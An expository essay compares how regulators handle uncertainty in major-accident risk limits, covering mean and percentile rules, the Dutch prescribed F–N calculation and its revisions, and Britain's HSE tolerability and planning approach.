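The plant fails the test on the mean with 30 runs and passes with 300, although nobody has learned anything new about the plant. The chance that its true frequency exceeds the limit is still 16%. An estimate of the 95th percentile from 30 runs would also be imprecise, but further runs would bring it closer to 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the limit, so more runs alone would not get the plant approved.

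The 2022 recertification is an example of uncertainty that more runs cannot reduce. The EPA disagreed with several of the Department's assumptions, including one about boreholes. In the model, nothing escapes if somebody drills through the repository and later seals the hole with one continuous plug. The Department had raised the share of such plugs from 4% to 40%, based on boreholes in the surrounding potash-mining area. The EPA replied that drillers there often obtain waivers from the requirement for continuous plugs, and that a borehole through the repository would probably qualify for one. Returning to the earlier method raised the mean release at a probability of 0.1 from 0.069 to 0.079 units.

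The chemistry mattered more. The Department assumed an even split between two chemical forms of plutonium, while the EPA considered the more soluble form overwhelmingly likely. The EPA also found errors in the chemical database that made some dissolved concentrations about ten times too low. All the EPA's changes together raised the mean releases to about 2.4 times the Department's figures. The releases were still only about one-sixth of the limits, and the EPA thought they were probably overestimated, because the Department had made pessimistic assumptions about an abandoned part of the repository.

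In 2014, by comparison, the upper confidence limit at a probability of 0.1 was only about 5% above the mean. This kind of confidence limit is calculated as if the model's assumptions were correct, and every additional run repeats them. A percentile rule would not have solved this problem by itself either, because a percentile curve reflects doubt about the chemistry only if the analysts include the alternative assumptions in the family of curves and give them weights.

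### Earthquake design at the 84th percentile

The argument about incentives has led to a specific proposal for nuclear structures. The American design standard, ASCE 43, sets a target mean probability of unacceptable performance of 1 in 100,000 per year for the most important structures. To find the level of shaking to design for, engineers combine a hazard curve, which shows how often the ground shakes harder than a given level, with a fragility curve, which shows how likely the structure is to fail at each level.

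*Explicit Incorporation of Uncertainties in Determination of Safe Shutdown Earthquake* (Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor, 2019) argues that a mean-based method can make greater uncertainty an advantage. One reason is that the standard specifies the weak end of the fragility curve, with a chance of failure of no more than about 1% at the design level. Greater uncertainty about the structure's strength widens the curve, so the same 1% point implies a higher median strength. With a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.3, the median strength is twice the design level, and with 0.6 it is four times. The underlying formula therefore allows a lower design level for the structure that is less well understood. The simplified formula in the standard leaves out this dependence, so knowing the structure better does not change the design level it gives.

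Uncertainty about the soil can have a similar effect. In a worked example by Hashemi and colleagues, the case with the most uncertain soil had the lowest design level at about 15 cycles per second, where the shaking was strongest. Uncertainty about the soil's resonance frequency had spread the peak over a wider range of frequencies.

Their remedy is to set the target at the 84th percentile of the yearly failure probability, which for a lognormal distribution is one standard deviation above the median on the logarithmic scale. They calibrate the method so that a well-investigated site keeps its present design level. The level falls for sites with less uncertainty than this benchmark and rises for sites with more. At one nuclear plant, it fell by 11% for a building with a detailed computer model and rose by 9.5% for a pump house with a crude one. The design code would set the credit for the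 structural model by assigning a value to each method of analysis, which would make it harder for engineers to gain an advantage by claiming more certainty than they have.

Under the proposal, people living near a well-studied plant could face a higher chance of failure than those near a less well-studied one. In the worked example, the mean failure probability is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year when uncertainty is low, almost twice the 0.73 × 10⁻⁵ when it is high. Hashemi and colleagues defend this by arguing that current limits on the mean are very strict because the estimates are so uncertain, so a more reliable estimate justifies a more lenient limit.

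However, the size of this effect depends on an approximation. The calculation treats the ratio of mean to median as roughly constant, but for a lognormal distribution the ratio grows with the uncertainty. The table compares the published means with means recalculated using the published spreads and the exact lognormal ratio.

| Uncertainty | Standard deviation of the logarithm | Published mean | Recalculated, 84th percentile | Recalculated, 95th percentile |
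|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Moderate | 0.83 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| High | 1.1 | 0.73 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.83 × 10⁻⁵ |

Over this range, a strict 84th percentile rule allows almost the same mean risk whatever the uncertainty, so it hardly differs from a strict mean rule. A 95th percentile rule with the same calibration would preserve most of the intended reward for knowledge. The recalculation is only a rough check, because the published spreads are averages over many vibration frequencies and real hazard curves are not exactly lognormal. But it suggests that the proposed reward comes largely from the approximation rather than from the 84th percentile itself.

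### Whether the percentile is arbitrary

Critics of percentile rules can ask why the regulator should require 95% confidence rather than 90% or 99%, a choice that matters a lot at the example plant.

| Required percentile | Frequency at that percentile, per year | Reduction needed to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 80th | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | none |
| 90th | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | factor of 1.5 |
| 95th | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | factor of 2.5 |
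| 99th | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | factor of 6.5 |

The evidence about the plant gives no reason to choose one of these rows over another. The mean avoids this problem because the total-probability argument identifies it as the value to use.

One reply is that the regulator also chooses the height of the acceptance line, and can set it together with the percentile. Hashemi and colleagues do this when they calibrate their method to a well-investigated site. The percentile then determines how strongly the rule penalises a plant whose uncertainty is greater than the benchmark's, rather than how safe an ordinary plant has to be. This is a narrower question, which regulators can discuss openly.

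A regulator can also defend a choice of percentile by defending a judgment about how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose that licensing a plant above the limit is 19 times as bad as rejecting a plant below it. If p is the probability that the plant is above the limit, licensing has an expected loss of 19p and rejection an expected loss of 1 − p. Licensing is better when p is below 1/20, which is the same as requiring the 95th percentile to be below the limit. By the same calculation, a 90th percentile rule corresponds to a ratio of 9 and a 99th percentile rule to a ratio of 99.

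This derivation assumes that every breach of the limit is equally bad. A plant just above the limit counts the same as a plant a hundred times above it, although the second would kill far more people on average. If the harm from a breach grows with its size, the regulator has to consider how far above the limit the frequency might be, and the mean becomes more relevant. The derivation fits best where the breach itself is the harm, for example because the regulator has promised residents that no plant will exceed the limit.

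Even without an agreed ratio, a regulator can make the choice of percentile less arbitrary by fixing one for all plants before seeing any results. Choosing it afterwards would invite the suspicion that the regulator had picked the statistic to suit the site, as Nevada suspected of the median at Yucca Mountain.

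## How the Netherlands prescribes a single calculation

A regulator that compares a mean or percentile curve with the line needs a family of curves, and different analysts may produce different families for the same plant. The Netherlands avoids this problem by prescribing the calculation. Analysts must use the same software, accident scenarios and failure frequencies for every site, so each site has one official curve. The uncertainty remains, but regulators do not formally consider it when they compare the curve with the line.

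### The Dutch line and its legal status

For sites that handle dangerous substances, the line is

F(N) = 10⁻³ / N² per year

and it applies from 10 deaths upwards.

| Deaths N | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths | Once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million years |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion years |

The line is this steep because it is meant to prevent social disruption. *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, a 2006 report by the inspectorate of the Dutch environment ministry (VROM), argues that larger accidents disrupt society disproportionately. Pipelines have a separate line, which applies per kilometre.

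At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year, 500 times lower than the limit for the example plant. Even the 5th percentile of the plant's family of curves, 5 × 10⁻⁶, is more than 12 times the Dutch limit. The plant would lie far above the line whether the authority used the mean, the median or any percentile it might plausibly choose.

A Dutch authority could still license it, because the line is an orientation value and not a hard limit. The first criteria for societal risk came from a 1984 policy paper on liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), according to *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL*, a March 2026 note from RIVM, the national public health institute, on the scope and limits of the prescribed method. The inspectorate says that in 1993 the environment minister defined the line as a value from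 which authorities may depart if they give reasons.

A 2004 decree on industrial sites, known as Bevi, required an authority that granted an environmental permit, or approved building near a site, to justify its decision by stating the societal risk and the possible measures to reduce it. Ministerie van VROM's *Evaluatie Verantwoordingsplicht Groepsrisico* (2010) explains that the government chose this duty over a hard legal norm so that local authorities could weigh a change in societal risk against the other effects of a development. RIVM (2021) similarly describes societal risk along transport routes as something administrators have to account for, and as a means of preventing social disruption.

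The Environment and Planning Act replaced this system in 2024. A local plan must now take into account the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. The wording that RIVM quotes contains no maximum frequency, and RIVM attributes the comparison with the line to the 2004 decree. One respondent on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation website, wrote that F–N curves are not directly part of the Act but expected authorities to keep using them for their plans. Authorities may therefore now use the line more out of habit than because of legislation.

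Dutch law is stricter about the risk to one person at one place. For homes and other vulnerable buildings, it sets a hard limit of a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The calculation assumes that the person stays outdoors there all year without protection. Analysts draw the limit as a contour on a map, and homes may not lie inside it. The same prescribed method produces this contour and the F–N curve, so any change to the method affects both.

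### One calculation for every site

The analyst enters the site boundary and each tank, pipe and pump into a program called Safeti-NL, and adds the scenarios and failure frequencies for each piece of equipment from an official manual. The analyst then selects a weather station and enters the surrounding population. For each scenario, the program calculates how much of the substance would escape, how it would spread and how many people it would kill. It then combines all the scenarios into an F–N curve.

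The regulations prescribe specific versions of both the program and the manual. RIVM stresses that they do not allow analysts to depart from the prescribed inputs or use other software. For example, a company with excellent maintenance records cannot replace the official failure frequency of its pipes with a lower one of its own. Analysts still have some freedom where the manual offers a choice or does not cover a situation, but they have to explain their choice in the report.

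RIVM's reasons for standardising the method are that it reduces the differences between analysts' results and moves debate about whether the method is right from individual permit applications to the national level.

Both reasons come from experience. The Netherlands first standardised its risk calculations in 1994 and published more detailed guidelines, the "Purple Book", in 1999. Yet a comparison in 2001 found that consultancies still reached different results. When the inspectorate of the Ministerie van VROM examined the country's most hazardous chemical sites in 2005 and 2006, it found that analysts disagreed even about whom to count. A fertiliser plant in IJmuiden had two F–N curves, one with workers at neighbouring companies and one without them. The guidelines allowed both curves, and authorities accepted them.

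Analysts also disagreed about how much of a substance to assume. One decree required the average quantity on site and another the maximum that the permit allowed, so a company could need two calculations for two procedures. Using the maximum could greatly overstate the risk, for example by assuming that a whole tank farm was filled with toxic acrylonitrile because the permit allowed it. The average was more realistic, but it depended on company information that was hard to verify, and the risk could rise later without a new decision by the authority. The inspectorate recommended a single approach, and in 2008 the government prescribed Safeti-NL and a calculation manual.

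The strongest argument for prescription is equal treatment. Two companies with identical tanks and surroundings should not receive different verdicts because one hired a more optimistic consultant. Prescription also makes decisions predictable. A company can calculate its official curve before it buys land, and a developer can check beforehand whether new flats would push a nearby site's curve over the acceptance line.

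Local authorities also have reason to want a fixed method. The 2010 evaluation for the Ministerie van VROM found that they lacked the knowledge to judge whether a calculation used the right information and was technically sound. With a prescribed method, a municipality only has to check that the analyst followed the instructions, whereas if companies could choose their own models, it would have to assess competing theories of how a chlorine cloud spreads. The evaluation found that even checking against the instructions was difficult, because many reports did not state what information the analysts had used.

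However, a fixed method gives a company little reason to study its own failure rates, because the results cannot affect the official curve unless the government changes the method for everyone. Under a percentile rule, better knowledge can help a plant obtain its licence. Some safety improvements also leave the Dutch curve unchanged. The 2010 evaluation found that analysts could include safety measures in the calculation only to a very limited extent.

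Prescribing a single calculation also replaces analysts' separate errors with a shared one. If an official frequency is five times too low, the curve of every plant that uses it is too low by the same factor, and the agreement between analysts may make the frequency look more reliable than it is.

### What the official curve represents

A storage tank can leak through a small or large hole, lose a pipe, burst or be overfilled. The Dutch method represents all of these failures with three scenarios: the whole tank fails at once, its entire contents escape within ten minutes, or the liquid leaks through a hole 10 millimetres wide. RIVM explains that this keeps the calculation manageable and that there are too few data on failures to support a finer division.

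This simplification can make the calculated effects very different from those of a real accident. For a continuous leak from a railway tank car, the method assumes that the liquid shoots out horizontally through a round hole 75 millimetres wide, one metre above the ground. The bottom of a real tank might instead tear open and release the liquid downwards, which would greatly change the size of the pool and the spread of the vapour.

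The method also assumes flat, empty surroundings, although buildings and dykes can block a gas cloud or concentrate it. The physical models are based on a limited number of experiments, often small and with few substances, but analysts apply them to other substances and much larger releases. RIVM considers the method suitable for setting zoning distances uniformly, but does not recommend using it without further work to predict gas concentrations, heat or blast pressure at a particular spot in a built-up area.

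These assumptions do not all err in the same direction. The table gives some examples from RIVM's note.

| Assumption | Likely effect on the calculated risk |
|---|---|
| A drifting gas cloud that ignites late always does so at its largest size | too high |
| Releases from equipment above ground are horizontal and unobstructed | usually too high |
| Nobody attacks or sabotages the site | too low |
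| Accidents that take more than a few hours to develop kill nobody, because there is time to evacuate | too low if the evacuation fails |
| Emergency measures stop every release within 30 minutes | too low if they fail |
| People inhale toxic gas at a height of one metre | too low for some releases from high up |

RIVM is investigating the basis for the 30-minute assumption. It leaves out sabotage partly because its probability is hard to estimate and changes with the geopolitical situation, which makes it unsuitable for land-use planning.

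Because the Dutch method assigns no probabilities to the uncertain inputs, the official curve is neither a mean curve nor a percentile curve. It may be close to the mean at one site and far above or below it at another, and nobody can tell which from the official calculation alone. A site whose curve is below the line passes the prescribed calculation, but this implies no particular level of confidence about the true frequency.

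The line has also influenced which accidents enter the calculation. Analysts must include every scenario with a frequency of at least 10⁻⁹ per year and may ignore rarer ones. RIVM explains that this threshold comes from the 2004 decree, in which the line reaches 10⁻⁹ at 1,000 deaths. But the F–N curve is built from the summed frequencies of scenarios. If a large complex had 50 scenarios that each killed 1,000 people with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year, an analyst could leave out all of them, although their combined frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year is 25 times the line's value at 1,000 deaths.

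Suppose the example plant's limit is again 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the official frequency for its one accident is the median, 5 × 10⁻⁵. The plant then complies by a factor of four, and the calculation leaves out the 16% chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit. If the government later raised the official frequency to 3 × 10⁻⁴, the plant would fail, and so would every other plant with the same equipment and surroundings, although nothing at any of them had changed.

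### What happens when the method changes

Such changes can be large. To estimate how many people a toxic gas kills, analysts use a probit function, a formula that relates gas concentration and exposure time to the chance of death. In 2015, a panel of experts thoroughly revised the method for deriving these functions. By 2020, the panel had produced new functions for 40 substances. Six were stricter than before across the whole range that RIVM examined, 13 were stricter for some combinations of exposure time and chance of death, and 16 were less strict.

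In *Consequentieonderzoek probitrelaties*, a study for RIVM, Zonneveld, Kieskamp and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of replacing the old toxicity functions with new ones. They collected the calculation files of real companies and pipelines, and the software's developer ran each file once with each set of functions. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference between the two curves came from the toxicity functions.

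| Change in the F–N curve | Number of files |
|---|---|
| New curve entirely higher | 28 |
| New curve partly higher, partly lower | 10 |
| New curve entirely lower | 17 |
| Total | 55 |

Zonneveld and colleagues compared each curve with the line by calculating the ratio of the curve to the line at each number of deaths and taking the highest value. A ratio above 1 means that the curve crosses the line. In nine cases, the ratio rose from below 1 to above 1. Some of these were pipelines, for which the comparison is only indicative because the study used the line for industrial sites throughout. But at least six must have been industrial sites, because only four of the 13 cases whose ratio rose and ended above 1 were pipelines, and one of those four had started above 1.

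At one major chemical site, the ratio rose from about 1 to 185. Zonneveld and colleagues attribute this to the new function for chlorine, hydrogen chloride or both, and suggest that the lethal area may have come to include many more people. The Dutch line is steep, which amplifies this kind of change. The ratio equals F × N² / 10⁻³, so at a constant frequency, a 13.6-fold rise in deaths raises the ratio 185-fold. A single revised input thus changed this site's official result by more than the 100-fold range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the example plant's frequency.

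The study shows that an official curve can lie far from the one the same software produces with newer data. It does not show how the revision would affect Dutch industry as a whole, because RIVM looked mainly for sites with substances whose functions might become stricter, and companies and authorities supplied the files voluntarily.

The new functions also enlarged many of the contours for individual risk, which has a binding limit. In 13 of the 62 situations in the study, Zonneveld and colleagues expected existing buildings, mostly homes (about 3,400), to fall inside the contour for the first time. The law then requires measures, which can include removing the homes.

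The people who submitted the files described eight of these cases themselves, and in four they saw no feasible and affordable solution. One of the four involved 1,955 homes, and the proposed remedy was to reassess the toxicity functions. The number of homes inside a contour is not evidence of how toxic a gas is, although the functions might have contained errors. A method that changed in response to such complaints would no longer estimate the risk.

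The ministry can also avoid these consequences by waiting to adopt new findings. RIVM publishes up-to-date versions of the manual and software, but reports that the ministry does not immediately prescribe some changes because they could disrupt land-use planning and force the ministry to deal with existing buildings. A site can then have two curves, the official one and one based on current knowledge. RIVM advises users to take the latest findings into account, including the most recent toxicity functions, although the law prescribes the older calculation.

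A reasonable argument for delay is that people bought homes and companies invested on the basis of the old contours, and a method that changed every year would lose much of the predictability that justifies prescribing it. But if the ministry keeps an outdated toxicity function, residents can't see the concession being made. The ministry could instead adopt the new function and openly allow existing homes a higher limit or a longer transition period, so that residents would know their estimated risk and that the government had decided to tolerate it.

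The concern for stability also affected the latest software. According to a letter on Internetconsultatie.nl, the supplier agreed to add no new physical models to version 9.2 and, as a rule, to keep changes in the area of the risk contours below 10% in test cases, compared with version 8.8. Version 8.8 already differed from the version then in legal use. Schulenberg, op den Dries and Mentink (2024), in *Consequentieonderzoek / NERI*, recalculated 59 companies with both versions and found that some contours grew and others shrank. The change brought only one additional vulnerable building inside a contour, but the contours for some toxic liquids grew for reasons the analysts could not explain, and they recommended further research.

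According to another document on Internetconsultatie.nl, companies have an interest in such changes because a contour could move even if nothing at the site had changed. Schulenberg and colleagues examined only contours. In the consultation response about F–N curves, the respondent criticised them for this and asked whether the government would extend the study to societal risk, since otherwise nobody could see where problems might arise. The government prescribed version 9.2 in 2025.

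### How authorities treat the line

Prescribing the calculation was meant to let authorities concentrate on deciding whether the benefits of a site or a building project justify the risk. But many authorities have treated the line as a pass-or-fail test. The Ministerie van VROM inspectorate found in 2006 that they often considered any risk below the line acceptable and stopped looking for ways to reduce it. Some approved new buildings until the curve reached the line.

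Experts sometimes encourage this reading. In a letter attached to a local land-use plan, Mahesh, an engineer at RIVM, assessed a store of explosives and called the situation safe if F × N² divided by the orientation value was at most 1. The societal risk for the nearby homes was almost 45 times below the line. But this test uses the orientation value to define safety, although authorities are supposed to weigh that value.

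The problem also arose when Gooijer, van Vliet and colleagues (2007) designed maps of societal risk for planners. The maps in *Groepsrisico op de kaart gezet* coloured areas red where the curve exceeded the line and green where it was far below. Some workshop participants objected that red suggests a ban where none exists, and that green suggests safety even though an accident could still kill people there. Others found the colours intuitive, and the researchers kept them.

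If authorities treat the line as a test, companies have a reason to look for ways to pass it. In 2001, safety reports suggested that 13 major chemical sites might exceed the line. By March 2006, the inspectorate counted only one that still clearly exceeded it.

| Why the site no longer exceeded the line | Sites |
|---|---|
| Technical measures, such as storing less of a dangerous substance | 6 |
| New calculation | 5 |
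| Division of the company | 1 |
| Still above the line | 1 |

About half of the sites had become safer, sometimes at considerable expense, but five got below the line through recalculation. Some of the new calculations may have been more accurate, since the companies used newer or more refined methods. Even so, the five cases show how much the verdict depended on the method before the government prescribed one.

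After Shell transferred parts of a chemical plant in Rotterdam to other companies, each company calculated its own curve and compared it with the line separately, although the total risk to the neighbourhood stayed the same. Prescribing the calculation does not by itself prevent this, because the prescription covers how to calculate the risk of a site but not how many companies a site should contain. In the extreme case, the curves of ten neighbouring companies could each lie exactly on the line, while the curve of a single company that owned all ten plants would exceed it tenfold. The inspectorate recommended adding up the risks of all the companies on an industrial estate.

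Gooijer and colleagues report a related criticism from two government advisory councils. The councils considered it unfair to apply the same line to an LPG filling station and a chemical complex with many installations. They also found societal risk hard for administrators to use, partly because it is a curve rather than a single number or a contour on a map. They wanted a measure that covered all the risks in an area, or some other measure of social disruption.

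The only site still clearly above the line in 2006 was Chemelot, a large industrial estate in the south of the country. The inspectorate's table gives the number of deaths at three frequencies, and Chemelot did not exceed the line by much at any of them. Its curve reached 115 deaths at a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year, where the line allows 100, and 400 deaths at 10⁻⁸, where the line allows 316. In terms of frequency, the curve was above the line by factors of 1.3 and 1.6 at these two points. A modest change in the method could have removed the excess or made it much larger.

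The inspectorate also identified 12 other companies whose curves were below the line but within a factor of ten of it, and checked the calculations of ten of them. None contained an error large enough to hide a breach. This was a useful check on the arithmetic and the inputs, but it could not reveal errors in the method itself. The later revision of the toxicity functions showed that results can change by more than a factor of ten even if every analyst follows the instructions.

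The duty to give reasons was meant to prevent mechanical use of the line, but the 2010 evaluation for the Ministerie van VROM concluded that it had largely failed. Most of the decisions the evaluators examined contained no sign that administrators had consciously weighed the societal risk, and little or nothing about ways of reducing it. Administrators gave more attention to subjects with a hard legal limit, such as building on heavily polluted land, and many saw the duty as an unnecessary obstacle to projects they already wanted.

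Local societal risk had not fallen after the duty came into force and seemed to have risen. The evaluators could not say whether it would have risen more without the duty, because nobody kept national figures. They had also examined only cases in which authorities completed the procedure, not projects that authorities had dropped earlier for safety reasons. They recommended keeping the decision local but giving authorities a clear national goal, and publishing the level of societal risk every year.

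## How Great Britain uses cautious estimates and guide lines

British regulators leave more to judgement than the Dutch government, which fixes the calculation to avoid arguments about it at each site. For planning advice, they compare a cautious best estimate with a guide line. They account for uncertainty when they choose the inputs, so the result is a single curve.

### One point and the lines through it

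The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates major industrial hazards in Great Britain. Under its basic criterion for accidents with many deaths, set out in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is higher than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from the risk that ministers considered just tolerable around the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE wants people to interpret its criteria with common sense and not as rigid benchmarks. The criterion does not specify whether "estimated" means a mean, a median or something more cautious.

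The criterion covers a single industrial activity, such as everything that one company controls at one location. Ten companies on one industrial estate therefore each get a separate allowance, as in the Netherlands.

One point does not determine a line. The table compares two lines that both pass through the HSE criterion.

| Deaths N | Limit per year with a = 1 | Limit per year with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
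| 10 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites, uses the line F(N) = 0.01/N, which has a = 1. In a footnote, HSE argues that past accidents support this slope. At 1,000 deaths, the line allows a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, 10,000 times the Dutch value.

HSE also had a reason not to choose a steeper line. O'Donnell (2009) reports in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* that a literature review found little evidence that society objects to accidents simply because they kill many people at once. Dread of certain kinds of accident and whether a company or the government was to blame seemed to matter more. A later study for HSE found some support for considering the size of accidents in decisions, but its overall advice was not to build an aversion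 to large accidents into the numerical estimate.

The guidance for inspectors also converts the line into an expected number of deaths, with an upper boundary of 75,000 and a lower one of 520, apparently in deaths per million years. Adding up F(N) along the line from 1 to 1,000 deaths gives 0.075 deaths per year, which matches the upper figure. The lower boundary is supposed to be a hundred times stricter, but 520 matches a line that stops at 100 deaths. So anyone who turns the criterion into a single number has to choose both the line's slope and where it ends, and the 2001 document specifies neither.

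### What the line requires of an operator

HSE divides risks into three regions. It rules out unacceptable risks except in exceptional circumstances, regards broadly acceptable ones as insignificant, and allows the tolerable ones in between if the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For the risk of death to one member of the public, the tolerable region runs from one in a million to one in 10,000 per year. For societal risk, the inspectors' guidance sets the upper boundary at the line through the 50-death criterion and the lower boundary at a line a hundred times below it.

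The ALARP test comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. It multiplies the benefit by a factor of at least 1, which grows as the risk approaches the upper boundary. HSE mentions 10 as a suggested maximum but admits it is unclear how the factor should grow.

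An operator therefore still has duties when the plant is below the upper line. If the estimate for the example plant is the median, 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, it is a quarter of the upper line's value and 25 times the lower line's. The operator still has to look for further measures and either adopt them or show that they cost too much. HSE also expects every operator to follow established good practice, whatever the risk estimate.

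The inspectors' guidance calls the region above the line "uncomfortably high" rather than "intolerable". According to the guidance, HSE does not enforce reductions of purely societal risk, but asks operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and to consider larger improvements when they replace old equipment. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, think this policy probably explains the change of wording. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance.

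Stanley and colleagues, who are consultants, describe how companies have applied the two lines. They recommend that an existing site start from the middle of the tolerable region, at a tenth of the upper line's frequency, and then divide by ten again because a site may have about ten accident scenarios of similar size. A scenario that kills ten people then has a target of 10⁻⁵ per year, although the upper line allows 10⁻³ for the whole site. For a new site they recommend 10⁻⁶. But companies set their own targets, and the consultants have seen similar sites whose targets differ by orders of magnitude with little explanation.

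### Where the caution goes

In the 2001 document, HSE separates several sources of uncertainty and recommends a different remedy for each. Where data are sparse, analysts can calculate confidence limits and test how much the result changes when an input changes. Where the model is in doubt, HSE relies on peer review and, if nobody can test the alternatives, on expert judgement. For hazards that nobody has thought of, it recommends consulting a wide range of people.

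According to an appendix, analysts who know the likelihood and the consequences fairly well carry out a conventional risk assessment with assumptions they can test. As the likelihood becomes more uncertain, they give the consequences more attention, and in the extreme case they assume that the accident will happen. If the consequences are unknown, HSE deliberately assigns some to the hazard. It acknowledges that nobody can test the precautionary assumptions made under great uncertainty.

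HSE, however, criticises decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, because they systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public and lead to disproportionate spending. HSE's current land use planning methodology calls for assumptions that are cautious "but not pessimistic".

O'Donnell explains that the appropriate level of caution also depends on the purpose of the estimate. An operator wants to know which hazards contribute most to the risk, so it should use data from its own site where it can and may aim for a best estimate. HSE's planning advice has to remain valid for years while the site changes, so HSE generally uses data typical of the industry and makes a cautious best estimate. It also assumes that the site holds the maximum permitted quantity of each substance, because the operator may bring in that quantity at any time without further approval.

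One site can therefore have two F–N curves, one below the line and one that crosses it. The two can be consistent, because a company that stores 200 tonnes of a flammable gas but has a permit for 1,000 has a lower risk today than it might have in ten years, when people will still be living in any houses built now. But a resident who sees both curves needs to know which differences come from the permit and which come from cautious assumptions about failure rates or gas clouds, since only the latter concern epistemic uncertainty.

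HSE's inspectors use rougher tools, one of which estimates a site's societal risk from the highest possible number of deaths and the frequency of the event that would cause them. HSE warns inspectors that the inputs may be very uncertain and that the result indicates the level of risk rather than its absolute value. Inspectors use this tool mainly to decide how detailed the operator's own assessment has to be. The guidance also describes a procedure in which operators plot their accidents with error bars and divide the graph into the three regions, but the procedure does not specify what to do when a bar crosses a boundary.

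### The attempt to add societal risk to planning advice

When HSE advises local authorities on building near hazardous sites, it considers the people who would use a proposed development but not those who already live nearby. A town could therefore approve one small estate after another, each acceptable by itself, while the number of people within reach of an explosion kept growing. In 2007 HSE asked the public whether planning advice and safety measures at the sites should also consider societal risk.

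Operators' safety reports had shown that some accidents, though very unlikely, could harm many people. According to O'Donnell, HSE used these reports to estimate societal risk around all of the roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites in the country. About 50 of them (3.6%) exceeded the 2001 criterion. O'Donnell describes accidents that "could harm" 50 or more people, but the criterion concerns deaths. If HSE also counted injuries, fewer sites would exceed the criterion as written.

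The consultation drew 94 responses, which HSE summarised in *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 97% wanted HSE to use societal risk in controlling the sites and 96% wanted planning authorities to consider it. These respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are weak evidence of wider opinion. Some companies thought it unfair that they might have to pay for extra safety measures because planners had let the population around them grow. A small number of respondents, mainly from industry, called the calculations imprecise and warned against excessive caution.

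Respondents also disagreed about the form of the advice. HSE normally tells an authority whether or not it advises against a development. Of the 66 people who answered this question, 40 wanted HSE to present societal risk differently and 26 did not. Several suggested explaining the likelihood and consequences of various accidents, so that councillors could weigh them against a project's benefits.

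The campaign for change gained support after explosions and fire destroyed much of the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in 2005. In 2008 the Buncefield Investigation Board recommended that authorities consider the total population at risk whenever they decide on a new development.

HSE tested its proposals with three volunteer local authorities, whose areas contained seven major-hazard sites. It calculated societal risk for the existing population and for the population expected after the authorities carried out their development plans. Analysts could compare each F–N curve with three lines that divided the graph into four bands, from "broadly acceptable" to "serious concern or intolerable". All three lines gave large and small accidents the same weight.

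These lines were meant to guide the advice, not determine it. In O'Donnell's account, a curve "substantially above" the upper line would indicate significant societal risk and lead to firm negative advice, but he gives no number for "substantially". It is sensible not to treat a small excess as decisive when curves are this uncertain. But if HSE had meant a factor of two, the example plant would receive firm negative advice only if its estimate were above 4 × 10⁻⁴, and with a factor of ten, only if it were above 2 × 10⁻³. A developer could not tell in advance which factor applied, whereas a Dutch developer can at least calculate the official curve.

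HSE also considered maps, since planners have to decide where to build as well as how much. One map divided the surroundings into one-hectare squares and showed the expected deaths per year in each. A value above 0.01 would indicate that further development was inadvisable.

HSE planned to introduce societal risk into both planning advice and accident prevention in 2010 or 2011, if other government departments agreed. This seems not to have happened for planning advice. Stanley and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there was still no agreement to use societal risk in that advice, although in their experience HSE did consider it in some cases, such as schools and hospitals. They also reported that HSE, in its 2016 manual for assessing safety reports, told assessors to look at both individual and societal risk. The programme therefore affected the control of the sites more than building around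 them.

HSE's current planning method dates from 2002 and uses the risk to one person at one place. HSE draws three zones around a site. At their outer edges, a typical resident has a chance of 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million per year of receiving a "dangerous dose", which would severely distress everyone exposed to it and kill about 1% of them. HSE's advice depends on the zone and the type of development.

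| Example of development | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | no objection | no objection | no objection |
| Houses | advises against | no objection | no objection |
| Primary school or old people's home | advises against | advises against | no objection |
| Football ground or large hospital | advises against | advises against | advises against |

The number of new residents matters because large developments can move to a stricter row, but the existing population still has no effect. There is also no F–N curve to compare with a line. HSE leaves planning authorities to watch for gradual growth and to consult HSE when a developer splits a large project into small applications.

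### When developers challenge the estimate

A planning authority may overrule HSE, but the courts decided in a 1999 case involving Tandridge District Council that local authorities should give great weight to the technical advice of bodies such as HSE. An external review published in 2000 found that planning appeals largely upheld HSE's risk policies.

A recent case shows how much evidence a challenger needs. SOG wanted to build 545 homes at its business park in Runcorn, near a large chemicals complex. The local authority welcomed the plan, but the government took over the decision and refused permission on 9 March 2026, according to Place North West's *SOG defeated over Runcorn proposal*. The Secretary of State (2026) agreed with the planning inspector that SOG had not provided a full quantitative risk assessment covering various scenarios, and had not explicitly assessed the chance of a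 dangerous dose rather than death.

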